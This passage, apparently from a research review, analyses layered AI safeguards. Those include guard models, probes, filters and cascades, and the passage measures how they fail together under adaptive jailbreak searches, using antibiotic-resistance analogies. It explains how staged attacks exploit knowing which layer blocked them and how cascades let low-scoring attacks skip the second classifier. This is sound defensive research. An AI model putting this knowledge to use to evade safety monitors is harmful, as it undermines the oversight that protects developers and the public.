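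Researchers disagree about how much of the overlap comes from hard inputs. Yang scored each action's difficulty by how many of the other layers missed it, and could attribute 32% to 62% of the judges' excess joint misses to difficulty, depending on the details of the method. Kohli scored difficulty by how much people disagreed about an item. By that measure, difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the gap between the panel's accuracy on the main task and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved. The estimates may differ partly because the items that divide people are not always the ones that mislead language models.

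Whether to add another judge depends mainly on how hard the hardest attacks are. If each judge independently misses 20% of the hard attacks, a third judge catches 80% of those the first two miss. But if some attacks fool almost every language model, more judges will hardly help against those. All nine of Kohli's models got the same 51 items wrong, which suggests that such inputs exist, at least for that task. Even if each model had an independent 50% chance of error on an item, all nine would be wrong only about once in 500 times.

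## What happens to shared failures when the attacker adapts?

An attacker who keeps revising prompts can make a strong safeguard almost useless. Nasr and colleagues tailored their attacks to 12 published defenses and defeated all of them, most with success rates above 90%. They measured each defense alone, so a developer can't use their results to estimate how often two layers of a stack would fail together. They say their attacks also got past several detectors used in combination, but give no figures.

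*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, by Abrar Alotaibi and Moataz Ahmed, is the most detailed measurement of layers under adaptive attack. They attacked seven safeguards separately, in pairs and as a complete stack. Most of the layers stopped almost nothing, so it is hard to tell whether they share a weakness.

### Seven safeguards and two attacks

Alotaibi and Ahmed used 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark and two small open models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-chat. Llama 2 refuses harmful requests much more readily. They made Vicuna their main test because nobody can measure how failures overlap if there are hardly any failures. The seven safeguards were:

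- a guard model with 8 billion parameters, which checks both the prompt and the response
- an early probe and a middle probe, which read the model's activations at different depths
- a likelihood filter, which blocks text that the model finds improbable
- a token-anomaly filter, which looks for unusual text without using an AI model
- a system prompt, meaning standing instructions, that pushes the model toward refusing
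- a voting wrapper, which gives the model four slightly altered copies of the prompt, checks whether most of the answers are refusals, and returns an answer of the majority kind

The attacker was an automated search that was given the identity of the safeguard, could test candidate prompts against it, and could read the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers. It tried a median of 720 prompts per request. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran it three times against each safeguard, for a total of 300 attempts per safeguard. They then repeated the experiment with an unrelated automated attack that tried a median of 24 prompts per request. The table shows how often each attack got harmful help from Vicuna.

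| Safeguard | Larger search (720 prompts per request) | Smaller search (24 prompts per request) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| System prompt | 75% | 7% |
| Early probe | 75% | 21% |
| Token-anomaly filter | 74% | 24% |
| Middle probe | 73% | 21% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% |
| Voting wrapper | 65% | 19% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |

Five of the seven safeguards made no measurable difference to the larger search. Some figures are slightly above 74% because each search against a safeguard started from prompts that the search against the unprotected model had already produced, so it had more time to succeed. They don't mean that those safeguards helped the attacker.

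Some of these layers did very well on easier tests. The likelihood filter blocked every prompt from one fixed attack but none from the larger search. The middle probe blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests when the attacker sent them unaltered, but none of the 300 prompts the search prepared for it.

Only the guard model held up against the larger search, but it did much worse against the smaller one, which had a thirtieth of the budget. The smaller search got past the guard on 55 attempts where the larger one failed, and the reverse happened on six. The smaller search succeeded on 22% of attempts with no safeguard and 19% with the guard, so the guard stopped very little of this attack. A developer who had run only the larger search would have kept the guard and reported a miss rate of 3%, just as a laboratory that tests a drug on a single bacterial strain could overestimate how well the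 drug works.

### What "failing together" can mean

Suppose an attacker has 100 harmful requests and works against layers A and B separately. The attacker finds prompts that get 60 of the requests past A and 60 past B, and 50 requests are on both lists. Both layers therefore fail on the same 50 requests, though possibly to different prompts.

But the attacker used different prompts against the two layers. If the developer takes the 60 prompts that beat A and sends them to B, B might catch 55 of them. The attacker can then work against both layers at once, keeping only prompts that pass both, and might succeed with 30 of the requests. The example contains three different quantities:

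- Overlap by request: the attacker can get 50 of the 100 requests answered behind A and also behind B, using a different prompt each time.
- Overlap by prompt: B misses five of the 60 prompts that beat A.
- Success against the assembled stack: the attacker gets 30 of the 100 requests answered with both layers in place.

None of these numbers determines the others. Overlap by request can be large while overlap by prompt is small if each layer has a different weakness, so that the same request gets past each one with a different prompt. A small overlap by prompt does not guarantee a strong stack, because it is measured on prompts that the attacker prepared for one layer at a time. Prompts that beat both layers may exist even though nobody has yet had a reason to look for them. One layer can also change another layer's input, as when a system prompt changes the activations that a probe reads.

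Medicine has the same three quantities. The same patients may relapse on drug A and on drug B, with a different mutation each time, so shared relapses don't show whether any one mutation defeats both drugs. Data on shared relapses or shared resistance can't replace a trial of the combination.

The formula for the joint miss rate applies only when both layers see the same prompts, which is easy to overlook. Alotaibi and Ahmed say an earlier version of their own work measured overlap by request but described it as defenses failing on the same inputs.

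### Overlap by request

Some overlap in failures is expected because requests differ in difficulty. To measure this, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the larger search three times against Vicuna with no safeguard and compared which requests succeeded. The correlations between runs were 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, an average of 0.620. The correlation between two safeguards' failures has to exceed this baseline before anyone can attribute the overlap to the pairing.

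No pair's failures were clearly more correlated than the baseline. Among the 15 pairs that exclude the guard model, the correlations ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. Five were above the baseline, by at most 0.026, while the three baseline estimates differed from each other by as much as 0.094. The six pairs that include the guard had correlations of 0.110 or less, but the guard failed so rarely against this search that there were few failures to compare.

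A correlation near 0.620 is far from independence. The likely reason, visible in the table of results, is that when a layer stops nothing, the attacker in effect faces the bare model, so two such layers fail on the same requests, those the bare model answers. Two inert pills given to the same patients would look equally cross-resistant, because the same people would stay ill on both.

Palmer and colleagues found that test results for different drugs in R-CHOP overlapped far less than results from two tests of the same drug. But for the six safeguards other than the guard, repeated runs against the same safeguard had average correlations of 0.42 to 0.65, about the same as the correlations between runs against different safeguards. Replacing one of these safeguards with another therefore changed the attacker's results about as little as running the attack again.

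Alotaibi and Ahmed then estimated how much of the overlap comes from the requests themselves. They measured each request's difficulty by its success rate against the unprotected model and controlled for it statistically. The average correlation among the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171, so difficulty explained 71% of the correlation. With a different statistical model, the share was 83%.

This share varied with the search and the model. It was 48% under the smaller search and 34% on Llama 2. On Vicuna, the larger search succeeded with most requests, and the few that failed tended to be the same ones every time. The remaining correlation might come from a weakness the layers share, since they all surround the same model, or from the benchmark or the grading. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

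### Overlap by prompt

To compare the layers on identical prompts, Alotaibi and Ahmed took one run of the larger search and collected the final prompt for every request from all eight searches, seven against safeguards and one against the unprotected model. They gave all 800 prompts to every safeguard.

The likelihood filter and the early probe blocked none of them. The token-anomaly filter blocked seven, the middle probe 30 and the guard model 786. The likelihood filter and the early probe each passed along the bare model's own answer every time, so their correlation was exactly 1, which could be mistaken for complete cross-resistance. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend that testers always include the unprotected model in such comparisons. Without it, testers can't tell two layers that do nothing from two layers with the same flaw.

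Targeting a specific safeguard also made little difference. Excluding the guard, the average safeguard let through 71.7% of the prompts made to beat it and 69.5% of the prompts from the other searches. The search didn't need to adapt to most layers, because a prompt that worked on the bare model usually worked through them too.

On Llama 2, the token-anomaly filter stopped more prompts that would have succeeded than the middle probe did, although it blocked fewer prompts overall. Of the 800 prompts prepared for that model, the filter blocked 295, and many of those would have worked. The probe blocked 514, but Llama 2 refused nearly all of those itself, so the probe hardly changed which prompts succeeded. A developer who judged the two layers by the number of prompts they blocked would have wrongly preferred the probe.

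### Success against the assembled stack

Finally, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the larger search against several layers at once. They compared the results with a prediction from the separate tests, namely the share of requests that had beaten all those layers individually.

| Layers around Vicuna | Predicted from separate tests | Best single layer | Assembled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood and token-anomaly filters | 65% | 72% | 72% |
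| Middle and early probes | 67% | 73% | 75% |
| Middle probe and system prompt | 67% | 73% | 76% |
| Token-anomaly filter and voting wrapper | 59% | 65% | 66% |
| All six layers except the guard | 47% | 65% | 57% |
| All seven layers | 2% | 3% | 2% |

None of the pairs did better than its stronger layer alone. The six layers without the guard together let through 57.3% of attempts, 7.4 percentage points less than the best single layer, which let through 64.7%. The prediction based on separate tests was 47.3%, which would have been an improvement of 17.4 points.

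The same six layers around Llama 2 let through 6.3%, compared with the 1.3% predicted from the separate tests. The system prompt, one of those layers, let through only 5.3% by itself. With the guard included as a seventh layer, the search succeeded too rarely on either model for a useful comparison, seven times in 300 attempts on Vicuna and never on Llama 2.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and result to interactions between layers, but interactions can't explain all of it. Some did occur, since the assembled stack refused some harmless requests that no layer refused alone. But the likelihood and token-anomaly filters don't alter the prompt or the answer, and the share of attacks that got past both was still 7 percentage points higher than predicted.

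Chance in the search probably accounts for much of the gap. With no safeguard, one run succeeds on about 74% of requests. Given a correlation of 0.620 between runs, two runs both succeed on only about 67%, because each misses a few requests that the other succeeds on. If a developer tested two safeguards that did nothing, this method would predict that the pair lets through 67% of requests, while a real attacker would still succeed on 74%. This 7-point difference is about the size of the gaps for the four pairs, which range from 7 to 9 points.

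Multiplying the separate miss rates, as the argument for independent layers would suggest, gives a much worse prediction, about 14% for the six layers. A large part of the error arises because every layer was tested on the same model, which resisted 26% of attempts without any layers. Multiplying the six results counts that resistance six times.

A fairer calculation counts the model once and multiplies only the reduction that each layer achieves:

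0.74 × (0.74/0.74) × (0.73/0.74) × (0.72/0.74) × (0.65/0.74) ≈ 0.62.

The first fraction stands for the token-anomaly filter, and the others for the middle probe, the likelihood filter and the voting wrapper. The formula leaves out the system prompt and the early probe, which achieved no reduction. The result, 62%, is slightly higher than the 57.3% that the stack actually let through. This rough calculation suggests that the stack was weak mainly because its layers were weak. Shared failures beyond those of the model aren't needed to explain how much the stack let through.

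### Old models and noisy grades

Both models are far smaller and less well protected than the ones companies sell today. The experiment also tests only single-prompt attacks, with one set of requests and two kinds of search. A real attacker can choose among many approaches and hold a long conversation.

The grading was noisy as well. An AI grader judged whether each response was harmful, and its verdict changed 4.7% of the time when it graded the same response twice. It returned no verdict on 240 of 8,003 responses, which a second grader then settled. One of the two researchers also labeled 618 responses by hand, most of them difficult for the AI grader. With these labels, the baseline correlation fell to 0.594, and none of the 15 pairs exceeded it. The main finding therefore does not depend on the AI grader, though some of the small differences between layers might.

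Three runs were barely enough to estimate the baseline correlation. On Llama 2, two runs gave a baseline of 0.504, and every pair of safeguards fell below it. Adding a third run lowered the average baseline to 0.304, which left eight pairs above it. The attack succeeded on only about 15 of the 100 requests for that model, so a few changed outcomes could shift the correlation substantially.

This difficulty grows as safeguards improve. If two layers each miss 1% of attacks, a tester who tries 1,000 attacks should expect 0.1 joint misses if the misses are independent and 1.1 if their correlation is 0.1. Finding no joint misses is compatible with either case, and telling the two apart reliably would take many thousands of attacks.

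The best current models are close to this range. Gray Swan, an AI security company, tests models with jailbreaks that seek help with chemical weapons. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that a single attempt succeeds at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, both measured in November 2026.

A low success rate per attempt does not make a model secure against a persistent attacker. Britain's AI Security Institute found that every system it had tested could still be bypassed in some way, according to the government announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But Computer Weekly reports that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models.

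### Measurements on newer models

Several studies from 2026 measure combined safeguards around newer models, but in none of them does an attacker adapt to the assembled stack.

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested seven classifiers and probes as monitors for Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. The test used 647 harmful requests in several wordings, with no attacker. Karne set each monitor to flag 1% of ordinary messages, then measured separately how often it caught the requests that Gemma refused and those that it answered. In the wording that Gemma answered most often, every monitor caught refused requests at a higher rate than answered ones, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4. The middle probe on Llama 2 had the same shortcoming, since it mostly blocked prompts that would have failed without it.

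Karne traces the problem to the model and the monitors treating the same feature of a request's wording as a sign of harm. When a request lacks that feature, the model tends to answer it and the monitors tend not to flag it. This is closer to true cross-resistance than anything Alotaibi and Ahmed could show. Of the 21 pairs of monitors, 15 missed the same requests more often than they would if their misses were independent.

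Combining monitors helped very little once Karne held false alarms constant. On 344 requests that Gemma refused in one wording but answered in another, the best single monitor missed 153 while flagging 1% of ordinary messages. The best pair missed 108 but flagged 1.8% of ordinary messages. At that same 1.8%, the best single monitor missed only 116. When pairs flagged a request if either monitor did, and their total false alarms were limited to 1%, none beat the best single monitor. All seven monitors together missed 184.

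Seven monitors can do worse than one because they share a single allowance for false alarms, so each must flag fewer messages than it would alone. Splitting a fixed total dose among several drugs can weaken a treatment in the same way.

Combinations look much better against attacks that nobody has adapted to them. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) compared 15 defenses and many of their combinations. The three combinations they recommend cut the success of five known attacks by 85% to 100% on GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They chose the attacks for their success against unprotected models and acknowledge that this could overlook attacks aimed at particular defenses. They left out the strongest commercial models because attacks on them almost never succeeded in pilot tests, leaving too little to measure.

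Similar layers share some failures even against these fixed attacks. On two older models, one output classifier cut attack success by 67.0% and another by 70.8%. If their failures had been independent, the two together would have let through about 10% (0.330 × 0.292) of the attacks that succeeded without them, but they let through 16%. Four classifiers together still let through 12%. The comparison is approximate because the percentages are averages over several attacks.

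In *Blind, Not Weak* (2026), a paper on jailbreaks of models that accept images, two different kinds of defense clearly complemented each other, failing on almost entirely different attacks. Adding one to the other reduced attack success from 72% to 55% on a fixed set of attacks. The combination stopped attacks on 25 harmful requests that had succeeded against the first defense alone, but failed on eight that the first defense had stopped. False refusals did not increase, although at 64% they were already far too common for most uses.

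An attacker who prepares for a particular defense can overturn results like these, as the automated search did when Zhu and colleagues tested Anthropic's classifier. Yang's rules and judges missed largely different actions, but Yang warns developers not to expect that result to hold against an attacker who targets the actions both would miss.

### Whether the layers are independent

The six layers other than the guard do not meet the independence condition. In one run on Vicuna, prompts prepared for the unprotected model succeeded on 76% of the requests. When Alotaibi and Ahmed put those same prompts through each of the six layers separately, 54% to 76% still succeeded. As in cross-resistance, one change to a request was often enough to defeat both the model and several layers. This seems to be because most of these layers had almost no effect on the prompts, so their failure is weak evidence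 of how two strong layers would behave.

It remains unclear how an adaptive attacker would affect shared failures in the stacks around today's leading models. Karne's monitors share a weakness even without an attacker, while some pairs of defenses in *Blind, Not Weak* do not. Neither study shows what would happen if someone searched for prompts that beat both layers. Developers therefore have no good basis for multiplying the layers' miss rates to argue that a model is safe, and need to attack the whole stack instead.

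A test of layered defenses needs more than one kind of attack. The larger search had a 3.0% success rate against the guard model alone, and adding six layers reduced that to 2.3%. The smaller search had a 19% success rate against the guard model alone.

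## Are the safeguards applied at the same time?

Doctors combine drugs so that every bacterium is exposed to all of them at once. Safeguards around a model can fail to match this in three ways. A request may pass through only some of the layers. An attacker may learn which layer blocked a request and try to defeat that layer alone. A developer may add a layer only after attackers have learned to beat the existing ones.

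### Which layers check a request

The arrangement closest to a drug combination is a veto stack, in which every layer checks every request and any layer can block it. A single prompt has to get past all the layers, as a cell has to survive all the drugs. The layers don't have to run at the same instant, and their order matters only if one alters the prompt before the next checks it.

False refusals accumulate in a veto stack because each layer can mistakenly block harmless requests. The assembled stack in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* refused 83% of harmless test requests, compared with the 60% predicted from separate tests of its layers.

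In a cascade, a lightweight layer checks every request and sends only suspicious ones to a more resource-intensive layer, which decides whether to block them. *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI tools for finding security flaws, notes that a cascade acts only when both layers flag a request. The layers' detection rates therefore multiply, and so do their false-alarm rates. In a veto stack, where any layer can block a request, the miss rates multiply instead.

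The table compares the two arrangements for layers that each catch 90% of attacks and flag 1% of harmless requests, assuming their errors are independent. In the last row, the developer has set the first layer to flag more requests, so it catches 99% of attacks but also flags 5.5% of harmless requests.

| Arrangement | Attacks missed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 10% | 1% |
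| Veto stack | 1% | 2% |
| Cascade | 19% | 0.01% |
| Cascade with a looser first layer | 11% | 0.06% |

An attack gets through the cascade if either layer misses it. If m₁ and m₂ are the layers' separate miss rates, the cascade misses

m₁ + (1 − m₁)m₂

of attacks, while the veto stack misses only m₁m₂. So the second layer of a cascade is not an extra barrier to attackers. It spares harmless users from the first layer's mistakes, which lets the developer make the first layer much more sensitive.

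Overlapping errors also affect the two arrangements differently. If both layers missed exactly the same attacks, the veto stack's miss rate would rise from 1% to 10%, while the ordinary cascade's would fall from 19% to 10%. If the layers also shared all their false alarms, the cascade's second layer would never change the first layer's decision.

Developers use cascades mainly to save money. If the two layers cost c₁ and c₂ per request and the first passes on a share p of requests, the cascade costs an average of c₁ + pc₂ per request. *CT0* (2026), which describes an AI model for cybersecurity work, notes that this is cheaper than running the second layer on every request when p is below 1 − c₁/c₂. In Cunningham and colleagues' early cascade at Anthropic, the first layer was a small language model that passed on about 10% of traffic and accounted for 77% of the total cost. Replacing it with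 a probe helped make the system about eight times cheaper.

Since that probe sends about 5.5% of ordinary traffic to the second classifier, an attack avoids that classifier only if the probe scores it as less suspicious than those exchanges. This is much harder than staying out of the 0.05% that the system refuses. But if an attack does score that low, the second classifier never checks it, so that classifier's accuracy doesn't help.

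The equivalent in medicine would be a drug B that becomes active only in cells that drug A has damaged. A cell that resists A would escape B too, even if the drugs had unrelated targets. In the earlier example of 10⁸ bacteria, at least the 100 that resist A would survive this treatment, whereas two ordinary drugs would leave an average of 0.0001 survivors. A cascade can therefore produce something like cross-resistance between layers that work in different ways. A more sensitive first layer would miss fewer attacks, but the second layer still wouldn't check the ones it missed.

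Claude's refusal training is outside the cascade and can still stop a request that the probe has passed. The stack therefore has three blocking components, but an attack may have to beat only two.

Exchanges that do reach the second classifier get a weighted average of the two scores, so one layer's confidence can offset the other's suspicion. Suppose the system blocks any exchange whose average exceeds 2. A veto stack, which needs a higher limit to keep false refusals down, might block whenever either score exceeds 3. If the probe gives an exchange 0.5 and the classifier gives it 3.5, the average is

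0.55 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 3.5 = 1.85.

Averaging lets this exchange through, but the veto stack blocks it. If both layers give an exchange 2.5, averaging blocks it and the veto stack lets it through. Averaging is better at catching attacks that get moderate suspicion scores from both layers, and a veto is better at catching those that get a very high score from one.

Google DeepMind has tested a cascade in which the first layer, a probe, can also block requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) applies it to detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The cascade clears a request if the probe's score is low, flags it if the score is high, and sends it to a language model only if the score is in between. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model, the cascade sent about 8% of requests to Flash and had a lower error rate than the probe or Flash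 alone, although the margins of error were wide.

That error rate weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so it reflects convenience more than security. On requests that another model had disguised, the probe alone missed 42% and Flash alone missed 21%. In the cascade, a disguised request that gets a low enough score from the probe never reaches Flash. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

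OpenAI's misuse monitor for GPT-6 Astra is also a cascade, but its first tier screens for broad topics, while Anthropic's screens for jailbreak attempts. According to OpenAI, several fast classifiers check whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If any of them flags it, a slower model called the safety reasoner decides whether to block the response. An attacker may find it harder to hide a request's topic than its purpose, and to get past OpenAI's first tier would have to hide the topic from every classifier in it.

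A cascade may give up little protection. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced a single classifier that checked all traffic with a two-stage cascade, testers found serious vulnerabilities at almost the same rate, about nine per million queries. But the cascade also used newer classifiers, which could have hidden a loss of protection from cascading. *CT0* reports mixed results from a cascade that combines a model's quick verdicts with its slower written analyses. This cascade beat both methods at detecting phishing. But where one method was clearly better, the cascade did worse than that method alone, by 2 points in reviewing risky actions by AI agents and by 14 points in recognizing refusals.

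### What a refusal reveals

Even in a veto stack, an attacker who knows which layer blocked a request can work on defeating the layers one at a time. In the earlier example, two independent layers that each let through one attempt in 1,000 took about a million attempts to beat. If the system reveals that an attempt passed the first layer and failed at the second, the attacker may be able to keep what worked and change only what failed. The attack could then take about 2,000 attempts, 1,000 for each layer.

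A message that identifies which layer blocked a request lets an attacker build on a partial success, just as broccoli with only one toxin let moths build on resistance to that toxin. Bacteria get no such help from a drug combination, which usually kills cells that resist only one of the drugs.

In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) tested a pipeline of defenses on one set of dangerous requests. Standard attacks succeeded 0% of the time, a staged attack succeeded 71% of the time, and a staged attack prepared without access to the pipeline succeeded 33% of the time. The 71% figure assumes that the attacker can see which component blocked each failed attempt, according to the team's summary, *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*.

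The gap between 71% and 33% does not measure the value of hiding that information, because the second attacker had no access to the pipeline. Commercial safeguards may perform better than this pipeline, because companies probably use much larger models, or worse, because the researchers let theirs block 15% of harmless requests, far more than a commercial service could tolerate.

An earlier version of the paper, *STACK* (2025), recommends making all refusals look alike, whichever layer caused them. For example, when a classifier blocks a request, the developer can have the main model write the refusal. Response times can also reveal which layer acted, so the paper advises running every stage even after an early one has flagged the request.

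In a veto stack, running every stage on every request adds work only for the few requests that an early layer blocks. In a cascade, hiding whether a request reached the second stage would mean sending all traffic there or imitating the delay it adds. With the probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5, sending all traffic to the second classifier would increase its work about 18-fold and remove most of the savings.

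Even when all refusals look the same, an attacker can still tell that some layer blocked the request. Britain's AI Security Institute needed only that information for its automated search.

The paper also recommends restricting access to safeguard models and similar models. If attackers can download a similar model, or query one through a public moderation service, they can practice against that layer without facing the others. Training a safeguard on private data, or building it from an unreleased model, makes this practice less useful.

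Companies follow this advice only in part. Anthropic built its second-stage classifier from Claude Haiku 4.5, which the public can use but not download. OpenAI describes its safety reasoner as similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download. These facts don't show how well an attack prepared on the public model would work against the company's private one.

Companies also differ in how much their refusals reveal. When McKenzie and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4, its API showed which component had blocked a request, and they could infer the same for GPT-5. Developers may have good reasons to reveal that a safeguard acted. When a biology classifier for Claude Fable 5 fires, Anthropic redirects the request to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, and the user can see the change. A researcher with a harmless question still gets an answer and knows why it came from another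 model, but an attacker also learns that a classifier fired.

Telling attackers which layer blocked them helps them less if each layer is hard to beat alone. If one attempt in a million beats each of two layers, an attacker who can work on them separately still needs about two million attempts. OpenAI told four outside testing organizations which stages of Astra's stack had blocked their attempts, more feedback than ordinary users receive. None found a jailbreak that met the company's criteria, which covered both whether the jailbreak obtained prohibited help and how much it weakened the model.

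### Layers added one after another

Doctors avoid adding one new drug to a failing regimen because the surviving strain already resists the others. A developer who adds one layer after attackers have beaten the rest has a similar problem, because the attackers already have prompts that work against the old layers and only need to adapt them to the new one. If one attempt in 1,000 beats the new layer, they need about 1,000 more attempts. If the developer had introduced two such layers together, they would have needed about a million, provided that failed attempts did not reveal which layer had blocked them.

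OpenAI's release history partly fits this pattern. OpenAI says it has strengthened its cybersecurity safeguards with every launch since February 2026, when it first released a model it rated as highly capable in that field. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that read the model's activations and improved coverage of universal jailbreaks found in automated testing. For Astra, it focused on refusal training and on detecting misuse across several conversations. It also kept an updated version of the topic classifiers from GPT-5.5 and earlier models.

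But when a drug regimen is failing, resistant bacteria are already multiplying in the patient. OpenAI, by contrast, made many of its changes because a new model was more capable or its own testers had found weaknesses. If only the testers know of a jailbreak, the developer can add a layer before attackers learn to beat the old ones. The companies' public accounts rarely show which jailbreaks attackers already had, so readers cannot tell from them how often a new layer came too late.

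Anthropic has both replaced layers and added them. When Cunningham and colleagues introduced the exchange classifier, they chose the simpler design of dropping the old output classifier, though they could have kept both. This is more like switching drugs than adding one. The classifier that Anthropic trained in June 2026 against the jailbreak that Amazon reported is closer to adding a single drug.

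Anthropic has also made existing layers stricter. In its account of redeploying Claude Fable 5, Anthropic says it gave the model's classifiers a much larger "safety margin" than in any earlier launch. Elsewhere, it describes this margin as the harmless requests, and some low-risk ones, that the classifiers block as a precaution. A larger margin is like a higher dose of the same drug, with more side effects.

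Developers can replace several safeguards together far more easily than drug makers can produce several new drugs. They have to replace some with each new model, because its refusal training is different and because activation patterns differ between models, which is why OpenAI trains its activation classifiers separately for each one. Developers can also change a safeguard after release. Anthropic revised a safeguard that limits help with developing advanced language models so that it now routes requests to an Opus model, and updated the system card to reflect the change.

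Old jailbreaks may still work after the layers are replaced, so OpenAI tests them against new stacks. In its benchmark tests of Astra, no previously reported cybersecurity jailbreak or systematic variation on a known attack produced a successful exploit. Searches for new methods did find jailbreaks that obtained help with developing exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them.

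## Can safeguards be chosen to cover one another's weaknesses?

Bacteria that become resistant to one drug sometimes become more vulnerable to another. Biologists call this collateral sensitivity, and a pair of drugs with this property protects a patient better than a pair whose failures are independent. AI safeguards would have the same property if changing an attack to get past one layer made another layer more likely to catch it.

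### Collateral sensitivity in bacteria

Researchers first saw the effect in 1952 but largely ignored it for decades, according to *Assessment of Phenotype Microarray plates for rapid and high-throughput analysis*. In a well-known example, *E. coli* resistant to aminoglycosides (antibiotics such as streptomycin) is commonly more sensitive to β-lactams (such as penicillin), according to the review *Collateral sensitivity*.

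Aminoglycosides enter a bacterium with the help of the proton-motive force, a difference in charge and acidity across the cell's inner membrane. A mutation that weakens this force keeps the drug out. But the same force powers many efflux pumps, so the mutant is worse at pumping out other drugs. *Multidrug Resistance (MDR) and Collateral Sensitivity in Bacteria* describes an experiment by Lázár and colleagues, who sequenced 63 strains of *E. coli* that had independently evolved resistance to aminoglycosides. The resistance mutations weakened the force in several ways and also made the strains more sensitive to many other drugs.

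The effect is common in the laboratory but hard to rely on. In one experiment cited in *Collateral sensitivity*, 74% of the strains that evolved resistance to an antibiotic became more sensitive to at least one other. That is a weak condition when researchers test many drugs. If each of 12 other drugs had an independent 10% chance of working better against a resistant strain, 72% of strains would be more sensitive to at least one of them. To use the effect, a doctor needs to know in advance which drug will work better.

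Nichol, Rutter and colleagues emphasize in *Antibiotic collateral sensitivity is contingent on the repeatability of evolution* (2019) that this depends on whether bacteria become resistant in the same way each time. Several mutations may protect a cell from drug A, and perhaps only some of them make it more sensitive to drug B. Bacteria in patients also often become resistant by acquiring genes from other bacteria rather than by mutating, and most laboratory experiments leave this out.

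In the most useful pairs, resistance to either drug would increase sensitivity to the other. *Evolutionary stability of collateral sensitivity to antibiotics* calls this a double bind, which could in theory stop bacteria from becoming resistant to both. In experiments, collateral sensitivity has slowed the evolution of resistance both when drugs were given together and when given in sequence.

The model of Nyhoegen and colleagues leaves out collateral effects, but they would change p in its formula for the chance of successful treatment, e^(−pM), where M is the number of mutants resistant to drug A and p is the chance that each one takes hold. With 100 mutants and a p of 1%, the chance of success is 37%. If the mutants' extra sensitivity to drug B halves p to 0.5%, the chance of success rises to 61%.

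For AI safeguards, the equivalent is the share of attempts beating the first layer that also beat the second. In the earlier example of two independent layers, an attacker needed about a million attempts. If attempts that beat the first layer are one-fifth as likely as others to beat the second, the attacker needs about five million. But this is an average, and an attacker can search for the kinds of attempts that beat both layers.

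### Reading both sides of a conversation

A disguised request has to look harmless to the safeguards but remain clear to the model. If the answer is disguised too, the attacker must still be able to understand it. Anthropic's older system classified prompts and answers separately, and Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could exploit this. Some disguised the request so that the input classifier did not flag the prompt. Others got the model to give answers that looked harmless without the prompt, which the output classifier was not given.

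An exchange classifier first evaluates the prompt alone, then keeps evaluating the conversation as the model writes its response. A well-hidden request is often easier to recognize once the response begins, because the model has to decipher the request before it can answer. The classifier also has the prompt for context when the meaning of an answer depends on it.

The attacker therefore faces a problem similar to collateral sensitivity. An unusual disguise for the answer usually has to be set up in the prompt, where the exchange classifier can read it, so hiding the answer better may leave more evidence in the prompt. The trade-off isn't strict, because an attacker may find a disguise that needs little setup. Many disguises can also be understood without the prompt, and the exchange classifier's extra context matters less for those.

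Testers found serious vulnerabilities about half as often per query in the exchange classifier as in the older system, but the extra context may not be the only reason. The team based the exchange classifier on Claude Haiku 3.5, a larger model than the older system's output classifier, so the new system also had a more capable model reading the responses. The team reused its input classifier without special training for the task and let it read the response too.

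### Combining a probe with a classifier

An external classifier runs as a separate model and reads only the text of a conversation, while a probe reads the activations of the model that is answering. A disguised request may confuse a smaller classifier, but the answering model has to understand the request to give a useful answer, so its activations may contain signs of harm that the classifier misses.

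Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with two external classifiers, one based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other on a model about a third of its size. They used about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, none from testers whose attempts had been used in training. They set each classifier to flag 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary chats.

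The probe did better than the smaller classifier and almost as well as the one based on Haiku. About 1.4% of the attacks got past it. It also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did, so the 0.1% limit on ordinary chats understates how often it would flag a scientist's harmless requests.

The team then compared how the classifiers ranked the exchanges from least to most suspicious. The probe's ranking matched the Haiku-based classifier's less closely than the two external classifiers' rankings matched each other. All three were trained on the same kind of data, so the difference probably comes from their inputs. But this comparison doesn't show whether the classifiers miss the same attacks, because two classifiers could rank most exchanges differently and still both miss the few most dangerous attacks.

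Combining the probe with the Haiku-based classifier reduced successful attacks well below the level of either alone. Combining the two external classifiers helped only modestly. The combined score was a weighted average, and less correlated errors make averaging more useful. If two scores have errors of equal variance s² and correlation r, the variance of their average is

s²(1 + r) / 2.

Suppose that attacks score, on average, two standard deviations above the blocking threshold, and that the scores follow a normal distribution. One classifier misses 2.3% of attacks. With the threshold unchanged, averaging its scores with those of an equally good classifier reduces this to 1.8% if the two classifiers' errors have a correlation of 0.8, and to 0.5% if the correlation is 0.2.

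The team chose each pair's weights on the same exchanges it used to measure the result, which can make a combination look better than it is. This probably had little effect on the best pair, because equal weights did almost as well. A bigger limitation is that the team used a fixed set of attacks, none designed to beat the probe and the classifier together.

Adding a monitor that reads the model's activations doesn't guarantee different errors either. Karne's monitors for Gemma 4 included such probes, yet most pairs of monitors shared more misses than chance would predict. A model's activations may encode what a request means without encoding its harmfulness in a form that a simple probe can detect. Yang's rules and language-model judges work even more differently from each other, and they overlapped little, but no attacker was targeting them.

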